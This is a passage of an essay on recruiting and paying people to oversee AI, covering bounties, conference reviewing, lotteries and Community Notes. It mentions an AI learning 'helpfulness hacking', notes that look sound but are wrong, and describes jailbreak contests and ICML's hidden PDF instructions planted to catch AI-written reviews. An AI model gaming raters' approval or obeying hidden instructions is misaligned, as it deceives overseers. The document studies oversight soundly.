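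In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested how payment affects performance. They gave Israeli students a fixed fee to take a 50-question test. Students offered no further reward averaged about 28 correct answers. Those who also earned a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) per correct answer averaged 23, and those who earned one or three shekels averaged about 34.

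In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected donations for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs promised 1% of their total, which the researchers paid from separate funds, collected 154, and pairs promised 10% collected 219. Here even the larger payment did not fully make up for the harm of offering money.

One explanation is that payment changes what people think they are doing. A teenager who saw collecting for charity as a good deed may see it as a very badly paid job once offered 1% of the donations. The same could happen to a doctor who reports a scribe's mistakes to protect patients and then learns that each report pays 20 cents.

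Later research suggests that crowding out does happen, but far from always. In a Swedish experiment, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered some people about $7 to become blood donors. The share of women who agreed fell by almost half, while men's willingness did not change significantly. When people could give the $7 to charity instead, the effect on women disappeared.

Evidence from real blood drives is more favourable to rewards. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives and ran a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, larger rewards increased them more, and the share of donors who were ineligible to give did not rise. However, many of the additional donors had switched from nearby drives that offered no reward. A paid scheme for checking AI could likewise look successful while drawing reviewers away from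 unpaid schemes.

Chetty and colleagues also looked for crowding out. After the $100 payments ended, referees who had been eligible for them were no slower than those who had only ever had the four-week deadline. In Hillenbrand and colleagues' study, €0.90 more than doubled the share of online workers who took on more rating. These people were already working for pay, so the small payment didn't turn unpaid help into paid work.

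Small payments are therefore most likely to do worse than no payment when people would otherwise help out of duty or kindness and the sum is too low to matter as income. An organiser in that position could pay enough to matter, offer a donation to charity, or offer no payment.

### Awards

Recognition costs less than payment and doesn't put a price on anyone's time. Jana Gallus (2017) tested it on the German-language Wikipedia, where many newcomers make a few edits and leave. From about 4,000 promising new editors, Gallus randomly chose some to receive an award for their contributions. The award carried no money, and most recipients used pseudonyms, so it could do little for their careers. Still, it raised the share who remained active the following month by about 20%, and some of the effect lasted a year.

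Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt randomly awarded barnstars, the badges that Wikipedia editors give one another for good work. In their first experiment, published in 2012, the barnstars increased the output of highly active editors by 60%. When they repeated the experiment with a wider range of editors in 2014, barnstars increased output only among the most productive. Less active editors who received one were more likely to leave than those who didn't.

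The experiments had conflicting results for volunteers who had done little so far, perhaps because Gallus designed the award for newcomers, whereas a barnstar normally recognises substantial work. If Restivo and van de Rijt's result is more typical, awards could make participation more unequal by encouraging the busiest volunteers. That would be welcome in a scheme for finding faults, but less so in one for learning what the public finds acceptable.

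### What bounties for AI flaws buy

AI companies mostly pay outsiders through bounties. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for two attempts to find universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get a chatbot to answer a whole set of questions it should refuse. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype defence. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one.

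In February 2025, Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, although that count seems to include only those who got past the first of eight questions. Four got past all eight, on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 after the contest began, and decided afterwards to reward the other two successful entrants too, bringing the total to $55,000.

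That works out at

$$\frac{\$55{,}000}{4} = \$13{,}750 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3{,}700\ \text{hours}}{4} = 925\ \text{hours}$$

per success. Only one of the four had a method that Anthropic considered clearly universal, so by a stricter standard a single valid report cost $55,000. These figures leave out staff time and the computing needed for more than 300,000 chats.

Anthropic got this labour cheaply, paying prizes that averaged about $15 for each hour of effort, and 335 of the 339 participants earned nothing. Participants may have come for the challenge as much as the money, since the contest opened two days before Anthropic announced any prizes.

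A bounty can also be useful when nobody wins, if enough people tried. Three thousand hours without a success is some evidence that a defence is hard to break, but the same result from three people in one afternoon would mean almost nothing. Organisers should therefore publish the number of participants and hours along with the number of flaws found.

The price of a valid report depends heavily on how hard the flaw is to find. In the Gray Swan contest described earlier, the prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack. That average is useful for budgeting, but a new kind of failure is worth more than another example of a familiar one.

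OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That may persuade a skilled security researcher to spend weeks on a difficult problem, but it probably does little to widen participation, because few ordinary users could hope to earn it.

### How bounties attract bad reports

Anthropic used an automated grader in its public contest, so failed attempts took up little of anyone's time. Most reports are harder to judge. The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, shows what can happen when people have to read them.

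The project started paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. By mid-2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine reports, about $1,100 each, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. But the share of reports that described a real flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to a report on a talk by Stenberg in LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. By Stenberg's count, about a fifth of the reports in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", plausible chatbot text about flaws that did not exist.

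Paying only for valid reports does not prevent this. A person will send in a report if

$$p \times B > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that it wins, $B$ is the prize and $c$ is what the report costs to produce. Someone who spends five hours on a report and values each at $30 needs a 30% chance of winning $500. If a chatbot can write one for 50 cents, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. A prize too small to overcome the verifier's dilemma may still be plenty for someone who doesn't check at all.

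The project bears the cost of these long shots. If it pays $b$ for a valid report, every report takes $h$ worth of time to assess, and a share $v$ of reports are valid, then

$$\text{cost per valid report} = b + \frac{h}{v}$$

Suppose assessing a report takes $100 of a developer's time. If one report in six is valid, assessment costs $600 per valid report, on top of curl's average payment of $1,100. If one in 20 is valid, assessment costs $2,000 per valid report, which is more than the payment.

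Curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop had stopped being a problem by April, while reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15% or 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before the slop began. Almost all the reporters were still using AI, but most of their reports were now very good. Willison wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by May the project was getting more than one report a day. That suggests about one real vulnerability a week.

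The change may have come partly because money had attracted the wrong people, but AI tools were also getting much better at finding flaws, and developers of many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen it too. Still, curl clearly did not need to pay to get many useful reports. It was short of people to deal with them, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever.

Google's experience fits the less flattering view of bounties. Around the start of October 2026, it stopped accepting reports about its products through its bounty for open-source software. Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, quotes Google's reason, which was a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Better AI had evidently not improved the reports Google received. Martin works for a company that sells bug-finding tools and so has a stake in arguing that validation matters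 more than reporting, but Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, describes the same problem.

Other companies have restricted who can take part. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme, as Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. People have to apply for an invitation to the programme Anthropic launched in May 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. This selection keeps out many careless reporters, but it also occasionally excludes a stranger who would have found something important.

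### Raters who let AI do the rating

Companies that pay people for each item they review face a problem that Truebit's designers foresaw, which is that reviewers may collect the money without looking. OpenAI hires contractors to rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media, describes one such project, in which hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. They do much the same work as a volunteer crowd would, but as a paid job.

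A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying these contractors had fired several for having AI do the work. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another, who had been fired for this, described needing "a little boost" and feeling no joy in the work. A third person, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

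Cox's evidence comes from a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, so nobody can tell from it how common the practice is. The people who got caught may also differ from those who didn't. But if even a modest share of human ratings come from a chatbot, that is a serious problem for oversight, because human raters are there to notice what another AI system might miss. A rater who delegates the work may pass on a fault that the chatbot shares with the system being rated.

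To prevent this, the companies employ other contractors to check the raters' work for repetitive wording or suspiciously fast completion. OpenAI forbids these checkers to use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or to tell raters what made them suspicious. The checkers may also suspect genuine raters, since a person can be fast or repetitive too.

Volunteers have less reason to cheat in this way because they can stop when they get bored. However, points and rankings can create the same temptation as money.

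### Who can afford to take part

Mushkani (2026) argues in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* that unpaid public involvement in AI used by cities favours people with time and money to spare, and proposes compensating participants with Participation Credits. Suppose residents complain that a street-design program keeps leaving out wheelchair ramps. The developers would turn the complaint into a test and run it on each new version of the program. The residents would earn credits for as long as their test remained useful, for instance by catching the fault if it returned.

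This would reflect how one good report can keep helping for years. But if credits depended on catching faults, residents would earn nothing from a test that developers always took care to pass, even though that test might do the most good. Mushkani also warns that compensation can lead to gaming and coercion, and has so far tested the format of the records but not whether credits attract participants.

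The same pay rate attracts some people more than others because it is worth more to them. Academic studies typically offer at most $10 an hour. That is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, as Dai notes, but can be a significant sum in poorer countries. A study that recruits worldwide at that rate may therefore get mostly people for whom it is decent pay, and their views on what a chatbot should say could easily differ from everyone else's.

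Researchers rarely explain how they decide what to pay participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Most studies that reported pay gave no reason for the amount, though a few referred to the minimum wage or a platform's recommendation. Nearly half offered a bonus on top of basic pay, usually for good performance. Kaur and colleagues point out that these choices can affect participants' behavior and therefore a study's results.

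Pay matters most when a task needs a particular kind of person. Panels chosen by lottery often pay their members so that people on low incomes can attend. Small payments do little to attract people with well-paid jobs. A hospital that offered $10 an hour for checking its AI scribe, for example, would attract few doctors, though they are the people most likely to notice a wrong dose.

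## Does assigning reviewers work better than an open call?

A hospital that can't attract doctors with $10 an hour could ask specific doctors to check specific notes. It is hard to tell whether this works better than a report button, because open calls and assignments usually involve different people and tasks. The journals of the European Geosciences Union (EGU) allow a closer comparison because they open each paper to invited referees and everyone else in the field at the same time.

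### Invited referees and everyone else

*Interactive public discussion, peer review, and publication in ACP* describes the rules at Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics, the largest of these 19 journals and the first to review papers this way. Each paper stays open for comments for six weeks. Any scientist who registers may comment under their own name, while referees may stay anonymous. The editor keeps inviting referees until at least two agree to review the paper, and extends the discussion if their reports are late. Every paper therefore gets a full review even if nobody else comments.

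When journals assign referees to a preprint and also invite anyone to comment, usually few people besides the referees do. *Review of interactive open-access publishing with community-based open peer review* (Ervens, Carslaw and colleagues, 2025) counts 250,000 comments on 60,000 preprints since 2001. Only about 5% came from the wider community, ranging from 3% to 17% between journals, and referees' comments were about ten times as common. These figures imply roughly one community comment for every five preprints, compared with two or three referee reports for each preprint. Some community comments may not be independent, because a paper's co-authors can post in the same category.

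The comparison is a little unfair to the open call. Readers know that referees will examine every paper, so they have less reason to do it themselves. But readers of the biology and medicine preprints described earlier had no such assurance on the site, and 93% of those preprints had no comments.

When outsiders do come, they tend to comment on the same few papers. A 2016 paper by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues drew 110 comments from the first author, the editor, two referees and 26 outsiders. Ervens and colleagues found that the most discussed papers were often opinion pieces, reviews or critiques of other papers. Some heavily discussed papers improved a great deal, while others had major flaws and never reached final publication. Assigned reviewers gave every paper a minimum of scrutiny, and the open call added much more for a few controversial ones.

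### Naming one person

Meta has tested whether it helps to name one reviewer instead of a group. Its engineers review one another's code changes, and the author of a change often sends it to a whole team. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues suspected that team members were leaving these reviews to one another (*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, 2023). The researchers randomly split 12,500 authors into two groups. When an author in one group chose only a team, software also assigned the review to one of the three people it ranked as most suitable.

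Naming a reviewer cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. Reviewers spent as long looking at each change as before, so they don't seem to have rushed. Changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer than usual, though one engineer had worried that the new assignments would take time away from other reviews.

This is strong evidence that naming a reviewer speeds up a review, but weaker evidence that it would lead to more reviews, because a change at Meta can't go into use until somebody accepts it. These reviewers are also employees, who can't ignore a request as easily as volunteers can.

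Rigby and colleagues also tried to take some work off the busiest reviewers. In a trial with 28,000 authors, the software moved less busy colleagues up its list of suggestions. Authors then picked the top suggestion for only 20% of changes, down from 30%, because they skipped people who had time but lacked the right experience. The workload of the top-ranked reviewer fell by 18%, far less than the 73% predicted from past data. A hospital would probably have the same difficulty if only two of its doctors understood a rare disease.

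Personal requests can also make participation more unequal, because an organiser who wants replies has good reason to keep asking the same people. In four open-source projects, the best predictors of whether someone would respond to a review request were their experience and how often they had taken part before.

### Matching volunteers with work

Volunteers are more likely to take on a task that suits them. In 2007, Dan Cosley and colleagues introduced SuggestBot, a program that suggested Wikipedia articles that needed improvement and were related to ones an editor had worked on. Its suggestions led to roughly four times as many edits as random suggestions. The same team had already tried matching volunteers with tasks on MovieLens, a film recommendation site whose users help maintain its information about films. *Using intelligent task routing and contribution review to help communities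 build artifacts* reports that even simple ways of matching 197 contributors with work had large effects on how much they did.

Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2020) personally asked academic experts to help improve Wikipedia articles. With the basic message, 45% of the experts were willing. Interest was 13% higher when the message mentioned a private benefit, such as a likely citation of the expert's work. A close match between the article and the expert's field was one of the best predictors of a long, high-quality contribution. Some who agreed may not have contributed, but 45% is far above the rates that open calls usually achieve.

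Community Notes directs its volunteers more loosely, through the note requests described earlier. X introduced these in July 2024 and alerts its top writers once a post has five requests, but the writers can ignore the alert. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues counted 5.9 million requests from 1.7 million people in the first ten months, so many users were willing to flag posts.

Users requested notes on 2.4 million posts, but only 6.3% of those posts got the five requests needed to trigger an alert. Nearly half of all requests went to posts that never reached that threshold, so those requests had no chance of helping. Among 98,685 English-language posts that did reach it, 53.6% got a note, but only about 12% got one from a top writer after the fifth request, and some of those writers may have found the post on their own. The alerts also tended to come late. The fifth request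 typically arrived 13.4 hours after the post appeared, compared with 8.2 hours for the first note.

Requests did seem to change what writers worked on. Political posts were less likely than others to get notes, but top writers chose more of them after an alert. Raters also found the resulting notes more helpful and less divisive than other notes. Chuai and colleagues attribute this partly to writers choosing requested posts that were more clearly misleading. But an alert to thousands of writers is still an open call, and each can leave the post to someone else. X could check whether asking one writer by name works better, in a test similar to Meta's.

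### Making authors review

Organisers can also make reviewing compulsory. AI conferences have moved towards this because they receive more papers than volunteers are willing to review. In 2025, CVPR, a computer vision conference, required all qualified authors to review. It also rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because of "highly irresponsible" reviewing, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*.

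ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for several conferences on language technology, drew on CVPR's experience for its own rules. Its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) told all authors to register as reviewers or as area chairs, who supervise reviewers. If they didn't, ACL Rolling Review would automatically reject their papers without review.

Other conferences use different penalties. At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, authors who also served as reviewers in 2025 could not see the reviews of their own papers until they had submitted the ones they owed. The conference also reserved the right to reject the papers of anyone who wrote particularly poor reviews. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) calls this pilot successful, without giving figures, and extends similar rules to area chairs. In 2026, ICML, another large conference,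 required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper, and anyone submitting four or more papers had to serve in some role. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer who misses deadlines or writes low-quality reviews may have all their papers rejected, regardless of merit.

Few people seem to defy these rules completely. The organisers of EMNLP (2025), a language technology conference, judged only 69 of 13,048 reviewers (0.5%) to be highly irresponsible. But they counted only people who had at least three papers to review, submitted no reviews despite several reminders, and never reported an emergency or delay. This test was very lenient, since someone who wrote one careless review out of three would have passed.

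The penalty also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong. Some asked to remove the offending reviewer's name so that their paper could go ahead, but EMNLP refused because this would have broken the rules on authorship.

Compulsory reviewing hasn't ended the shortage of reviewers either. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that submissions rose 62% between January and May, from 10,518 to 17,087, while the number of reviewers rose only 23%, to 10,636. If each paper needs three reviews, the average load rose from 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per person. The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more work to people with several submissions. They acknowledged that this might harm quality, and said they would be unable to find volunteers to replace anyone they excused.

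### What compulsory reviews are worth

Mandatory reviewing brings in people who would never have volunteered, some of them poorly suited to the work. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, and its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) warns that recruiting on a larger scale raises the chance that less experienced people will handle a paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of about 300 language technology conference papers that cited non-existent works, argues that penalties and unfamiliar topics make it harder for reviewers to be thorough. Reviewers had missed the false references in these papers, but volunteers might have missed them too.

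Reluctant reviewers can also have AI write their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML tested for this in 2026. Some reviewers had agreed not to use large language models, while others could use them for limited help. In each paper's PDF, the organisers hid an instruction for any language model reading the file to include two phrases in the review. Human readers would not see the instruction, and the phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both phrases by coincidence. A person also checked every suspicious review.

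ICML's organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used AI after promising not to. These reviewers had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers.

The true rate of cheating was probably much higher than 1%. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but reviewers could avoid detection by rewriting the text, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. The total used to calculate the 1% also includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI help, so the rate among those who had promised to use none must have been higher.

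These figures don't show that compulsion made people cheat. The other 108 offenders were not the nominated reviewers of any paper still under consideration, so some of them may have been ordinary volunteers. To compare the rates of cheating in the two groups, we would need to know how many honest reviewers each contained. Agarwal and colleagues also did not judge the quality of the reviews they deleted.

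Conferences can compel authors to review because authors badly want their papers accepted. Organisers of crowd oversight seldom have that much power over the public. A hospital could require its doctors to check ten AI-written notes a month, and a chatbot company could make users rate an answer before they ask another question. But users in a hurry would probably click anything, and it would be hard to tell which ratings were thoughtful.

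### Choosing people by lottery

Sortition, or choosing participants by lottery, is meant to reduce self-selection. Organisers of a citizens' assembly typically invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw members from the people who reply so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and other traits. Members usually get paid, hear from experts and discuss a question over several days.

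Most people ignore the invitation. In a 2021 *Nature* paper on a method for running these lotteries, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues put the usual acceptance rate at 2% to 5%. Climate Assembly UK, commissioned by the British Parliament, wrote to 30,000 households in 2019 and chose 110 people from about 1,700 replies. That many replies can easily fill an assembly, but it still depends on an unusually willing minority.

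Stratification, which means drawing a set number of people from each group, corrects some of the imbalance. Suppose half the population has a degree, and 6% of graduates accept an invitation compared with 2% of everyone else. If the organiser invites 10,000 people, 300 graduates and 100 others will accept. A simple lottery among these 400 would give a panel that is about 75% graduates. If the organiser instead draws 20 people from each group, the panel of 40 matches the population on education.

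But the organiser can correct only for traits that somebody has measured. Suppose a share $p$ of the population distrusts AI companies, and these people accept invitations at a rate $a_d$, while everyone else accepts at a rate $a_t$. The share of volunteers who distrust the companies is

$$s = \frac{p\,a_d}{p\,a_d + (1-p)\,a_t}$$

If half the population distrusts AI companies and those people are three times as likely as everyone else to accept, they will make up 75% of the volunteers. If this is equally true of graduates and non-graduates, about 30 of the 40 panel members will distrust AI companies, even though the panel is balanced by education.

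Climate Assembly UK guarded against this problem by also selecting members according to how concerned they were about climate change. An organiser can do the same for attitudes to AI if there are good figures on those attitudes for the whole population. Traits such as confidence or a liking for debate are harder to correct for, and they probably affect both who accepts an invitation and what they say.

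Courts get much better attendance because jury service is a legal duty. The National Center for State Courts surveyed American state courts in 2007 and found that roughly one person in ten ignored a jury summons or failed to appear. Courts also excuse or disqualify many people, so even a compulsory lottery doesn't produce a perfect cross-section of the public. Few governments would want to fine people for declining to check an AI system's answers.

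### Public panels on AI

*Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) introduces an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and argues that opinion polls give only a broad idea of how the public would judge different proposals. Tang's ministry tried a fuller process in 2024, when it texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people to discuss online how to deal with fraudulent advertisements, including those made with AI.

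The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a simpler two-week exercise with 1,000 Americans who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants saw two statements at a time about how to make AI safe for the public and chose the one they thought more important. They could also add their own. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond.

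The participants surprised the organisers. They wrote only 44 of the 136 statements, but these included all of the top five. If their statements had been no more popular than the organisers' own, that would have happened about 0.3% of the time. The organisers had mainly wanted to learn which risks AI companies should test for, but participants cared more about good governance than about any single risk. (Statements added late may have had fewer votes, which makes extreme scores more likely, so luck could explain part of the result.)

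The organisers still controlled what participants could vote on, and removed statements they considered impossible to act on, such as one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. Self-selection returned at the end, when six participants met OpenAI to discuss the results. The Collective Intelligence Project chose them from the first few people who expressed interest, after checking in conversation that they were serious and available.

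### Four ways to find reviewers

Nobody seems to have tried all four approaches on the same AI system, so the table draws on different tasks and different kinds of people.

| | Open call | Personal request | Compulsory duty | Paid lottery panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | Usually low, with occasional crowds | Often around half of those asked | Highest, if the organiser can enforce it | 2% to 5% accept, but the panel fills its seats |
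| Representativeness | Poor, and often unknown | Limited to people the organiser can identify | Good within the group that has the duty | Best, for the traits the organiser balances |
| Quality | Ranges from a compliment to a major discovery | Good when the task fits the person | Uneven, with some people doing the minimum | Informed general judgement, little specialist skill |
| Cost | Cheap to start, but someone must sort the replies | Time spent finding and reminding people | Enforcement, appeals and resentment | Highest per person |
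| Unexpected problems | Best chance of finding rare ones | Good within the reviewer's field | Mostly limited to the assigned item | Good for neglected concerns, poor for rare faults |

Assignment does better on most of these measures. It also lets an organiser decide which items get reviewed, so a dull clinical note can get as much attention as a sensational one. Assigning reviewers a random sample of notes gives a much better estimate of a scribe's error rate than counting voluntary reports.

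### Where the open call wins

An open call is better at finding faults that the organiser has not thought of, especially when only a few users ever see them. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 10,000, all of whom have the same rare disease. A random panel of 100 people has only about a 1% chance of including even one of them. If the chatbot has a million users, 100 will get the dangerous advice. Even if each of them has only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

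$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

With ten million users, someone will almost certainly report the dangerous advice. This assumes that users recognise it as dangerous, and not all of them will.

The organiser could do better by asking specialists in that disease to test the chatbot, but would first have to suspect a problem. Nobody had asked Andres Freund, for instance, to look for the backdoor he found in XZ Utils.

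Outsiders can also check the work of assigned reviewers. ICLR publishes its reviews, and when its 2026 conference had problems with AI-generated papers and reviews, it thanked the community for identifying some of them and running large-scale analyses. Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, examined the whole conference without being assigned to and estimated that 21% of the reviews were entirely AI-generated. The company had a commercial interest in the subject, and its software can make mistakes. The organisers still relied on their area chairs to investigate suspect reviews and decide what to do about them.

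## How much AI output can the people who turn up check?

Once an organiser has found some reviewers, their work helps only if they examine a flawed answer, notice the flaw and get someone to act on it. The share of flawed answers that a crowd puts right is therefore roughly a product:

$$\text{share corrected} = s \times d \times a$$

Here $s$ is the share of answers that people examine, $d$ is the chance that a reviewer notices a flaw, and $a$ is the chance that someone acts on it. If people examine 1% of answers and notice half the flaws in them, and the developer fixes a tenth of the flaws they notice, then 5 of every 10,000 flawed answers get corrected. Doubling the number of reviewers would double that figure, and so would persuading the developer to act on a fifth of the reports instead of a tenth.

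### Why nobody can examine everything

Suppose a billion people each get one AI answer a day, and a careful check takes five minutes. Checking every answer would take about 83 million hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten million people.

Community Notes, one of the largest volunteer reviewing projects in the world, gives some idea of how much time volunteers might supply. The R Street Institute counted about 33.6 million ratings on notes written between September 2025 and late March 2026, and assumed each took a minute and a half. That comes to about 840,000 hours, or roughly 4,000 a day, which is about a twenty-thousandth of the time needed.

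Coverage can be low even when the material is public and the company has invited everyone to check it. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that crowdsourced notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

### What a random sample can do

An organiser doesn't need to examine everything to discover a recurring flaw, and a developer who understands a few examples can often fix the cause for everyone. Suppose a chatbot gives a particular kind of dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 answers. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen answers include no example is $0.9999^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about 30,000. More generally, for a 95% chance of catching at least one example, reviewers need to check about

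$$n \approx \frac{3}{p \times d}$$

answers, where $p$ is the share of answers with the flaw and $d$ is again the chance that a reviewer notices it.

| Share of these flaws that reviewers notice | Answers to check | Hours at five minutes each | Volunteers giving two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Half | 60,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| One in ten | 300,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |

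If reviewers notice half the flaws, the job takes 5,000 hours. Community Notes raters put in that many hours in little more than a day. The sample can be the same size whether a chatbot gives ten million answers a day or a billion.

A single report may not convince a developer. For a 95% chance of at least three reports of the same flaw, reviewers who notice half of the flawed answers would have to check about 126,000 answers, which would take 10,500 hours. An organiser who knows where to look needs far fewer answers. If the flaw appears in 1 of every 100 answers about a certain drug, checking 600 answers about that drug would be enough to catch one example and would take 50 hours.

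These calculations assume that every answer is equally likely to be checked, so they don't apply when volunteers choose what to check. Suppose the dangerous advice appears only in conversations about pensions, which volunteers find dull and check a tenth as often as they would if answers were picked at random. Their 60,000 checks would then have about a 26% chance of catching an example, instead of 95%. If nobody reported a problem, the organiser couldn't tell which chance applied. Volunteers might equally be drawn to the worst answers and find the flaw quickly.

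Random sampling also requires access to other people's conversations, which an open call does not. Usually only the developer can draw the sample, and it would need users' permission, or at least a reliable way to remove personal details, before letting strangers read the conversations. Volunteers would have to check whichever answers they were given, including the dull ones. In practice, the organiser would be assigning the work, even if it recruited the volunteers by open call.

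### Would reviewers notice the flaw?

Groups of ordinary people can judge news fairly well. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including one by Allen and colleagues (2021), in which crowds' assessments of the quality of news sources closely matched those of experts. Community Notes on X can be accurate too. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), a different team, found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by engineers who run the programme.

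These results are for groups, and a single volunteer checking a chatbot's answer will probably do worse. If each person judges an answer correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a panel of 11 will be right about 92% of the time. But using a panel for every answer would take 11 times as much volunteer time.

An organiser could save time by convening panels only for answers that a first reviewer has flagged. In the sample of 60,000, about six answers contain the dangerous advice, and first reviewers notice three. If they also wrongly flag 1% of the sound answers, they will raise about 600 false alarms. Panels of 11 could review all the flagged answers in about 550 hours. The panels would leave around 50 answers for an expert to examine, probably including the three dangerous ones.

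Rare flaws are also harder to notice. Psychologists have found that people who search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, miss it more often when targets are rare. Each of the 2,500 volunteers would check 24 answers, and only about six volunteers would see the dangerous advice. After twenty harmless answers in a row, many people would start to skim. An organiser could plant known errors, as Truebit does to keep its checkers honest, and measure how many of them reviewers notice. The planted errors might also help keep reviewers alert.

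Panels do not correct mistakes that most of their members share. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views and make everyday decisions. They found 506 situations in which its choices differed between groups. They then paid 500 Americans $3 each to choose which situation in a pair more urgently needed a review for bias.

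Participants prioritized cases with high stakes or broad relevance, and noticed problems that a statistical ranking might have missed. One pointed out that the program's choices about visiting a tent at a fishing tournament made Native Americans look less sociable than Hispanic people. But some participants let a stereotype pass because they believed it. The program more often had women than men set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, while another found it realistic. A larger crowd would not catch such a stereotype if most of its members thought it was true.

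### Do raters reward accuracy or polish?

Reviewers may also judge an answer partly by how it sounds. Users liked the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI later withdrew, and a visitor to Arena can vote for an answer without checking whether it is true.

The best recent field evidence comes from Community Notes, where the same raters judge notes written by AI programs and by people. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a program that wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes. The advantage was smaller among strongly partisan raters, especially on the right.

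Raters praised the sources of AI notes more often than those of human notes (58% against 51%) and less often called AI notes argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). Their preference for the AI notes' sources had some basis, since the websites those notes cited also scored higher on an independent scale of factual reliability. But raters who found fault with a note called it incorrect about as often when AI had written it (24%) as when a person had (23%). AI notes may therefore have done better because of their sources and tone, while being wrong about as often as human notes. Li and Bakker measured raters' approval and did not independently check whether the notes were true.

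The difference was also modest when the same person rated both kinds of note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

This might change if developers train programs to win raters' approval. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) warns of "helpfulness hacking", in which a program learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. A better program could also gather convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make its errors harder for raters to spot.

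### When AI writes and people rate

Despite this risk, Li and colleagues argue that AI programs should write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. A program can research a claim and draft a note much faster than a volunteer, and can cover obscure posts that nobody would otherwise check. People are better at handling breaking news, specialist subjects and posts whose meaning depends on context. Li and colleagues think public trust in Community Notes depends more on who judges the notes than on who writes them. Three of the nine researchers worked on Community Notes at X, so they had an interest in the plan's success.

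X has since carried out much of this plan, and AI programs have become the main source of published notes. In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown to the public each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). By May 2026, eight AI writers wrote the 50.3% that Indicator found.

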